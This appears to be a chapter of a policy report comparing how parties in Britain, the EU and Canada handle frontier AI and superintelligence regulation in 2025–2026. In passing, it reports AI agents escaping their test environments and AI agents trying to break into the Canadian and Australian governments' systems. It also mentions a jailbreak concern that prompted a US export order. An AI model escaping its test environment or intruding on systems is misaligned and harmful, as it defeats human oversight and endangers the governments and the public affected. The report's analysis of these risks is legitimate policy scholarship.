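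He has changed his argument to suit his audience. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he reminded Labour supporters of their manifesto's unmet promise of binding regulation. He told The Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, that superintelligent AI could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. He told the Commons that Britain needed to "take back control", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and an unusual phrase for a Labour MP. Conservatives who would reject a new regulator are probably most open to arguments about national security and sovereignty.

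ControlAI wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't define superintelligence by how clever a system is.

It would be reckless to test for this by building the system and seeing what happens, so the draft also covers three kinds of "precursors":

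- Resources, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- Skills, meaning an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.
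- Accelerants, chiefly automated AI research, where AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building other AI systems and choose their own methods without a person's approval at each stage.

It would be a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence or automate AI research. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could have to pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its systems without letting it watch. The home secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule.

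These provisions go well beyond a ban on superintelligence. Frontier companies already hand a growing share of their research to AI, and a model that is good at hacking is also good at finding flaws for defenders to fix. A laboratory in London could therefore break the law well before it had built anything that might overpower the police. ControlAI has a good reason for drafting the bill this way, since a ban on the finished system alone might take effect only after people had lost control of it. But someone could sincerely oppose superintelligence and still find the bill too broad.

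The ban would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. A company could still train a model entirely in California, so the draft also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold ministerial meetings about it at least twice a year. In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel acknowledged that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself, but he thought it would at least force the government to face the threat.

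### The letter and the government's refusal

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party (SNP) politicians, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. Among them were 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

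By then the government had already made clear, on the day of Sobel's speech, that it would not back a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Later in September, Burnham announced that he would seek a global agreement through the G20. This was close to the letter's second request, but the G20 presidency was an obvious opportunity and he may have needed no prompting.

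Bernie Sanders was preparing a ban in the US Senate at the same time, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on both bills. Sanders needed votes from a Republican majority. Sobel's party already had a majority, but its leaders did not want his bill.

The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. Sobel's bill is also missing from the list for 4 December, which includes 15 of the same 22. Sobel may have chosen a later date, as the MP in charge of a bill can. Even if listed, the bill would have had little chance of a debate, because it was not near the front of the queue. One Conservative, the member for Christchurch, had 13 of the 22 bills, and none of those was near the front either.

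Sobel probably never expected his bill to change the law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that backbenchers often introduce such bills to raise awareness. He got the attention of national newspapers and made ministers state a position.

### Labour's disagreement

The most direct reply to Sobel came from another Labour MP, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan. He complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Parallel Parliament records that ten months earlier he had told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The two statements are compatible but differ in emphasis.

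At Labour's conference that autumn he went further and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He also said copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, because developers train these models on enormous quantities of other people's writing. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

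John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material without permission, the owners can sue for infringement, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Narayan was really describing the cost and difficulty of getting permission for a very large dataset. Cost is a weak barrier to building frontier models, because some of the richest companies in the world build them.

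British copyright law also does little to restrict AI training done abroad. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI. Getty accused Stability of copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

Narayan was also relying on obstacles that his own government's plans would remove if they succeeded. The government wants more data centres, and in late 2024 it had proposed making it easier for AI companies to train on copyrighted work. Copyright law is also written to protect authors, and it doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous models. Under copyright law, an uncontrollable superintelligence would be as lawful as an obedient chatbot if its developer had paid for the data.

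Narayan's refusal to pass a law for show was easier to defend. Sobel's draft would create serious criminal offences and wide powers to search and shut down businesses, so a minister could reasonably want better evidence that it would work. But that is an argument for a different bill or more time, and it doesn't depend on copyright.

### Where each party stands

Labour and the Conservatives have the clearest positions, while some smaller parties have said little about frontier AI. The table classifies each party by its manifestos and the statements of its leaders and spokespeople, because individual members often disagree with the party's position.

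| Party | What it mainly addresses | Position on rules for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Existential risk and growth | Promised binding rules in 2024; now puts an international agreement first |
| Conservatives | Growth | Warn against overregulation |
| Liberal Democrats | Present harms, with growing interest in frontier AI | Peers have pressed for legislation |
| Greens | Present harms, including environmental ones | Favoured precautionary regulation in 2024 |
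| SNP | Nothing definite on frontier AI | Has politicians who support Sobel's ban |
| Reform UK | Nothing definite | No settled position |

Labour's two aims often appear in the same answer. In February 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the Lords, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, then promised to legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July, just before Burnham took over, a minister answering a question about AI legislation pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief). Burnham has since talked much more about human control, but he hasn't given up on growth.

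Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, is mainly worried that Britain will miss out on AI. In July 2026 she compared AI to the internet of the early 1990s and warned against regulating so heavily that "companies don't even come here in the first place" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She also complained that British industry pays four times as much for energy as American industry. "The cat's out of the bag," she said. "We can't control it." She seems to have meant that no government can stop the technology from spreading, so Britain should try to lead. Sobel also says that superintelligence can't be controlled, but concludes that nobody should build it. Badenoch was speaking before the alarm of September and might choose her words differently now.

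On AI, the Conservatives under Badenoch have little in common with the party under Sunak except a reluctance to legislate. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* describes how the party in 2024 still combined enthusiasm for innovation with a claim to lead the world in AI safety. Some Conservative peers disagree with Badenoch for different reasons. Fairfax fears human extinction, while Holmes wants rules for AI in general, to protect consumers, creative workers and investors.

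The Liberal Democrats have mostly treated AI as a matter of civil liberties and online harm. They stressed children's safety online at a recent party conference, according to ODI, a London institute that promotes open data. But Ed Davey also questioned Burnham about the model that Anthropic reportedly withheld, and some of his peers have taken up the issue of superintelligence. The party could add existential risk to its concerns without much difficulty, because it already wants AI regulation for other reasons.

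The Greens' 2024 manifesto called for a precautionary approach to AI, and The Loop recommended the party to voters concerned about ethics, inclusion or the technology's effect on the environment. The Greens' position is further from Badenoch's than any of the others, but this isn't evidence that they fear losing control of AI.

The SNP's most developed statements on AI come from the Scottish government it leads, whose 2021 strategy aimed for trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI. Westminster would be responsible for most laws on frontier AI, so the SNP has had less need for a policy. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's radical-right party, is the hardest to classify because it had no programme for frontier AI at the 2024 election and doesn't appear to have settled on one since.

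### Whether the parties are dividing

Journalists and pollsters have started looking for a party divide. In October Freedman published *AI as the next political divide*, a guest post from the polling company Focaldata, and in December PoliticsHome ran *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). For now, the sharpest disagreement in Parliament is between backbenchers and peers who want a British law on frontier AI soon and the leaders of the two main parties, who don't.

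Holding office explains only part of this. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties are friendlier to AI than opposition parties in the same party family, which fits Narayan's impatience and Labour's loss of interest in Holmes's bill. But Badenoch leads the opposition and sounds more favourable to the industry than Burnham does. Her party's ideology explains that better, and it could in time produce something like the American pattern, in which the main left-wing party demands control and the main right-wing party defends growth.

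The cross-party support for Sobel is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A backbencher needs allies in other parties to succeed, so campaigners seek out those allies and list their names first. Signing a letter is voluntary, and those who refuse don't appear on it. The Commons has not held a vote on a frontier AI law in which party whips told MPs how to vote. In the United States, the parties disagreed more once they were fighting over actual laws, and British MPs haven't reached that stage.

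A government bill on AI would force the opposition parties to take a position. Conservatives could cite Rishi Sunak whether they voted for or against it. Reform UK has no earlier policy to abandon, so Nigel Farage would be free to choose. He could welcome AI, as most radical-right parties do, or copy the American populists who attack the technology companies.

MPs may have to vote on Sobel's shutdown power sooner than Burnham would like. The government has no majority in the House of Lords, and if peers add the power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the amendment will go back to the Commons. Ministers would then have to accept it or ask Labour MPs to vote it down, only months after their prime minister warned that people could lose control of AI.

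## How coalition lawmaking handles AI risk in the European Union

The European Union has had binding rules for developers of frontier AI since August 2025, while neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress has passed any. The EU has these rules even though nobody there has as much control over lawmaking as Andy Burnham, who could put a frontier AI bill before Parliament and probably pass it with his majority.

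### The steps of an EU law

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can ask the Commission to propose a law, but they can't introduce their own bills the way Alex Sobel did in the House of Commons.

When a proposal arrives, a committee of MEPs chooses a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's changes and negotiates on its behalf. The other party groups each appoint a "shadow rapporteur" to bargain with the rapporteur. Two committees shared the bill that revised the AI Act in 2026, so it had two rapporteurs: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew. Their first draft contained only what they could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the shadow rapporteurs then published their own amendments.

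Meanwhile, national ministers work out the Council's position. Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate a common text in meetings with the Commission called trilogues. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) sets out this sequence for the same bill. Since the Parliament and the Council must both accept the final text, a group that loses a vote in the Parliament can still get its way if enough governments agree with it.

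Within the Parliament, the EPP usually decides who wins. In June 2026 it had 184 of the 718 members, going by the figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It could form a majority of 397 with the Socialists and Renew, or one of 377 with the three groups to its right. The Socialists, the Greens, The Left and Renew together had 311 members, well short of a majority. The EPP has used both of its possible majorities. In November 2025, for example, it passed a resolution on national parliaments with conservative and far-right votes, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved* reports.

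### From product safety to general-purpose models

The AI Act began in 2021 as a product safety law with protections for fundamental rights. It treated AI similarly to how the EU treats lifts or toys. The maker of a "high-risk" system would have to check it against safety requirements before selling it, keep records, and make sure a person could oversee it. A system counted as high-risk because of its use, for example as part of a medical device or to choose between job applicants.

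MEPs were worried about such uses, and wanted rules on AI's present harms, before ChatGPT was released. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied two hearings that a special committee on AI held before the Act. She found that members generally distrusted the technology, knew that it could discriminate, and wanted to regulate it. She chose hearings on bias and data, so her study can't show how much MEPs discussed catastrophes elsewhere.

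The draft had a gap, because a model that can write poems, computer code and legal letters has no single use to classify. Governments had already noticed the problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later, ministers agreed a position that left the Commission to decide how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted 499 to 28 for direct duties on developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Even then, MEPs paid more attention to police surveillance than to catastrophic risk. The main points listed in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* are a ban on biometric surveillance, labels for AI-generated content, and stricter treatment of systems that influence voters.

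### France, Germany and Italy resist

By October 2023 the negotiators were close to a deal that would place some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of the most powerful. In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed it. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology.

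France and Germany each had a national champion to protect, a domestic company that a government promotes for strategic reasons. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was Europe's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, Emmanuel Macron's former digital minister, advised the company, held shares in it and lobbied against strict rules. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, had just announced about $500 million in funding, much of it from large German companies. The European Conservative, a magazine hostile to the Act, quotes Mistral's warning that the law "could kill our company" and reports that foreign countries had tried to lure Aleph Alpha away.

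Party ideology can't explain this alliance. Macron is a liberal, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz was a Social Democrat, his economy minister Robert Habeck was a Green, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni leads a national-conservative party. The Parliament's two rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, insisted on binding rules even though they came from the same European groups as Macron's and Scholz's parties, respectively.

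National industry explains the split better, though not perfectly. Italy had no company comparable to Mistral. It may have joined France and Germany because its economy minister had just agreed with theirs to cooperate on AI, or because Meloni's government preferred light rules. Some German and French officials probably also believed the argument for regulating uses of AI, which many lawyers had made before either country's AI company mattered.

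The Council's voting rules gave the three governments a lot of power. Their countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 could not reach the required 65% without at least one of them. Blocking a law takes at least four countries, so the three would have needed one ally, but they could probably have found one.

The last trilogue, in December 2023, lasted 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Parliament kept binding duties for developers, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The three governments got a high threshold for the stricter duties, lighter treatment of open-source models, and a code of practice to help companies comply. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, though France and Germany hesitated first.

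Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed MEPs who had listened to months of argument about European independence. Aleph Alpha moved away from building large language models later in 2024. Ministers had shaped the law around the plans of these two young companies, and both changed them within a year.

### The vote on the AI Act

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The table lists the groups roughly from left to right, using figures from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

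| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Renew (liberals) | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| European People's Party | 97% | 1% | 3% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Identity and Democracy (radical right) | 77% | 2% | 21% |
| Members without a group | 56% | 19% | 25% |

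The Left was the only group to vote mostly against the AI Act, which it had criticised for protecting people too weakly, particularly from police surveillance. Three-quarters of the radical-right group voted for the Act, which regulates American technology companies. Nothing comparable has happened in the US Congress. However, the vote covered the whole Act, so a member could have supported it for its hiring rules or bans on manipulation without caring about frontier models.

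### How catastrophic risk entered the Act

The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

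The law presumes that a model is in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations, C, with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took nearly four times the threshold.

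Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Act allows for this by letting developers argue that a model is harmless despite its size, and by letting the Commission add smaller models to the category or change the threshold. When negotiators chose the threshold in December 2023, Mistral's public models were well below it and GPT-4 was one of the few thought to be above it. The strictest rules would therefore apply at first almost entirely to American companies.

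Developers in this category must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control.

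The code of practice, published in July 2025, is much more explicit. Independent experts wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, after consulting about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and may not release a model that exceeds it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and both European champions signed, but Meta refused.

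### Why this caused so little party conflict

Party groups could support the AI Act's systemic-risk rules without taking a position on whether AI might end humanity. A bill on existential risk alone would have forced them to take one. A Green could support the rules to protect fundamental rights, a Christian Democrat to protect public security, and a nationalist to restrain Silicon Valley. The final vote was on the entire package, so an MEP who thought extinction was nonsense could not reject these rules without also rejecting the consumer protections.

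Timing also helped, because the Parliament voted in March 2024, more than a year before the experts wrote loss of control into the code, and MEPs never voted on the code itself. The companies concerned were few and mostly foreign. The only real fight over the model rules was between the Parliament and three large governments. They disagreed about who should carry the burden, but hardly disputed whether AI could escape human control.

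No separate bill has come before the Parliament, so this comparison can only be a judgment. Some arguments that could have divided the parties had already been made. The European Conservative complained that the systemic-risk criteria were vague and could catch open-source projects, and it described AI safety in general as an excuse for governments to control what AI systems may output. Many American Republicans would recognise the argument. It had little influence on the EPP, and a majority for the Act would have been hard to form without the EPP's votes.

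MEPs did not have to debate loss of control to regulate it, so their support for the rules may be shallow, and their political groups have not had to defend a position on the issue to voters.

### The fight over simplifying the Act

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026, but the technical standards they needed to do so were late. The 2024 European elections had moved the Parliament to the right, and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report on competitiveness that regulation was holding European companies back. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

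The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to delay the high-risk rules and simplify parts of the Act. When MEPs proposed amendments in February 2026, liberals and conservatives wanted to exempt all industrial uses of AI from the Act and add measures to help business, according to Bertuzzi. The left wanted stronger enforcement and tried to undo most of the Commission's changes. This is the clearest left–right divide in the Act's history and closely resembles the enablement–regulation axis that Chueri and Törnberg found in national parliaments.

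The groups further right wanted to relax the rules even more. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Patriots for Europe, now the largest radical-right group, and the ECR proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring until August 2028. The ECR also wanted to exempt low-risk systems that companies use internally. Szczepanski's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that in March, Parliament's political groups were so deadlocked, particularly over the powers of the Commission's AI Office, that they considered splitting the vote in two.

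On 26 March, the Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*), so dozens of left-wing members must have voted for it. Yet the position would have exempted all regulated products that contain AI, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the left was in the minority, so it concentrated on winning a ban on "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced millions of such images that winter. According to Caroli, the left gave way on industrial AI because it expected the Commission and national governments to block the exemption later.

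The gamble nearly failed. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor and a Christian Democrat, personally lobbied other governments and the Commission for the exemption, disregarding the Social Democrats in his own coalition. France and Italy came to support him, reuniting the three countries that had resisted rules for models in 2023. Talks broke down at the end of April. On 7 May the negotiators agreed to exempt only machinery, one of twelve product sectors. Machinery will still have to meet equivalent requirements under its own safety law.

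The deal, described in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also banned nudifier tools and gave the AI Office more of the enforcement work. Caroli considers it a qualified success that left the core requirements unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the deal for changing so little, calling the changes more cosmetic than real and saying that the EU had merely bought time. The parties spent six months arguing about factory equipment, deadlines and inspectors. They left the rules on loss of control unchanged, and none of the main changes weakened the duties for models with systemic risk.

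The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Renew | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| European People's Party | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Patriots for Europe | 26% | 8% | 66% |
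| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Members without a group | 32% | 50% | 18% |

By the final vote, the left–right divide in the amendments had become a divide between the centre and both ends of the political spectrum. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, while the ECR, the Patriots and even Renew thought the bill simplified too little. A motion by the Patriots to reject the deal won only 135 votes. The ECR had supported the text at an earlier stage, and in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators* it accused the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness and then voting against it.

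The EPP could have tried to pass a more radical bill with these groups, since together they had enough seats for a majority. But most national governments didn't want one, and the August deadline left no time for a long fight with the Council. Ministers adopted the law on 29 June.

### Germany and France

Germany's policy has stayed similar under different governments, with chancellors from different parties supporting German industry. In 2023 a Social Democratic chancellor and a Green economy minister resisted rules on AI models, partly to protect Aleph Alpha. In 2026 the Christian Democratic chancellor, Friedrich Merz, defended makers of machines and medical devices. Party still matters within the government, since Merz's Social Democratic partners disagreed with him. Both governing parties belong to the European groups that negotiate most compromises, and 73% of the German MEPs who voted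 supported the final bill.

Of the French MEPs who voted on the AI Act in 2024, 89% backed it, but only 7 of 73 voted for its revision in 2026, and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of Renew and the Socialists mostly abstained and that the Patriots refused their support. Their reasons probably differed. The Patriots, who include the National Rally, France's largest party in the European Parliament, thought the bill too timid. The French government had sided with Merz in May, yet Macron's MEPs largely declined to vote for the result. French parties compete hard at home and seldom govern together, so they had less reason than the German parties to defend a shared compromise.

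The contrast makes it risky to infer a party's view of AI from its European group. A French Socialist and a German Social Democrat sit together in Brussels, but only one has to deal with a coalition partner.

### Calls for nuclear-style controls

Frontier AI came up again in the Parliament during the alarm of September 2026. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and a Christian Democrat like Merz, adopted Dario Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier". She planned to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their own efforts to slow down, but not to force them to do so (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). She also said Europe need not build the most advanced models to benefit from AI. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major change from a year earlier. If European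 leaders stop trying to build frontier models, they will have less to lose from restraint. But sceptical MEPs noted that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

When MEPs debated international AI rules on 22 October, some of the most ambitious proposals came from different parties. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China, as arms control treaties once did the superpowers. Axel Voss, from Merz's party, proposed international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and mandatory tests before companies release a system. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, found broad support for cooperation with both the United States and China.

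Three weeks later the Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The request was one item in a long text about AI in democracy and public administration, so the vote is weak evidence of how many MEPs fear losing control of AI. The resolution has no legal force. These proposals would control advanced AI but would not impose the ban on superintelligence that Sobel and Bernie Sanders want.

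The political groups stopped agreeing when the October debate turned to the EU's own rules. Kokalari told the Greens and Socialists that they were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. Lagodinsky cited reports of AI agents escaping their test environments in reply. The Greens and Socialists also attacked the Commission for withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation.

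Left and right can both support a treaty partly because it would mostly restrain American and Chinese companies, and because nobody has drafted it yet. A liability law, by contrast, would let Europeans sue European firms. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who answered for the withdrawal of the liability directive, said the Commission had supported it but national governments had been unwilling to take it forward.

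## Canada, Australia and Asia: industrial strategy, dependence and one-party rule

In Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan and India, ministers make most AI policy, and legislators have had much less to argue over than members of the European Parliament. These governments mainly want people to use AI, investors to build data centres, and foreign companies to keep selling them the best models. China builds its own frontier models and has no competing parties, so this section covers it last.

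| Country | Who governs | Main law or plan | Fines in that law or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals (centre-left) | AI for All strategy, 2026 | None |
| Australia | Labor (centre-left) | National AI Plan, 2025 | None |
| South Korea | Democratic Party (centre-left) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | Liberal Democratic Party (conservative) | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None |
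| India | Coalition led by the Hindu nationalist BJP | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | None |

Party ideology explains little of this. Three centre-left governments and two right-wing ones have all ended up with light rules.

### When foreigners lost access to Claude

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. DW reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

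Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everybody, so Americans lost access too. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. The government appears to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

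The company's other models kept working, so the practical damage was limited. But the order gave other allies the same reason as Britain to worry about depending on Washington. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls, which governments have more often applied to goods such as weapons and chips.

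Dependence of this kind weakens the case for strict national rules. As in Britain, a company can withhold a model from a country whose law it dislikes, which would hurt local businesses first. The American government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and that November South Korea promised not to discriminate against American firms in its rules for digital services. An opposition party can promise to be tougher, but if it wins it will face the same pressure from the companies and from Trump.

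Dependence can make a treaty attractive, as in the European Parliament, but it also gives politicians a reason to spend public money on domestic models. Few parties object to the spending.

It is hard to tell how much dependence contributes to light rules, because a government that only wanted economic growth would probably choose them too. Canada and Australia offer a partial test, since AI agents tried to break into both governments' systems in 2026.

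### Canada

Canada tried to regulate AI early. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. Opposition MPs and many outside experts objected that ministers were asking Parliament to approve an almost empty law.

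The responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered to name the categories and to add duties for general-purpose models. A committee had still not got past the privacy part when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended every unfinished bill. MPs never voted on a final text, so the bill's failure is poor evidence of which parties wanted AI rules.

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader, won the April 2025 election and did not bring the bill back. He appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who soon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. The Liberals had moved a long way from regulation towards enablement in under three years, during which both their leader and the American president had changed.

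Carney's government published its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, eight days before the order against Anthropic. It includes $2.3 billion for "sovereign" AI, a target of 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031, but no timetable for safety rules (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). Its main themes are job creation, sovereignty and adoption (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). The Conservatives, the main opposition party, called the 50-page document "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*), but that criticism doesn't show whether they want stricter or looser rules.

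Solomon had to say more about safety during the alarm of September 2026. When asked at a conference in Montreal whether AI poses an existential risk, he did not answer directly but said, "We take all the risks seriously," according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" and pointed to the $50 million his strategy gives Canada's AI Safety Institute. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to develop a safer kind of AI.

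Carney proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body he once chaired. The FSB monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates national regulators, but its standards are not binding until governments adopt them. Like Burnham's plan for the G20, Carney's proposal lets a prime minister take the danger seriously without first passing a law at home.

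Canada also has a national champion, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. At the same conference as Solomon, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to Dario Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. He called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He also thought that putting a number on the chance of extinction was misleading. His views give a minister who wants Cohere to grow another reason to avoid the word "existential".

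Some backbenchers and senators have gone further than the government. ControlAI, which wrote Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, started a Canadian campaign days before the strategy came out. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence that would let countries check each other's compliance. The campaign's supporters include former Liberal ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson and Conservatives such as Arnold Viersen and Cathay Wagantall.

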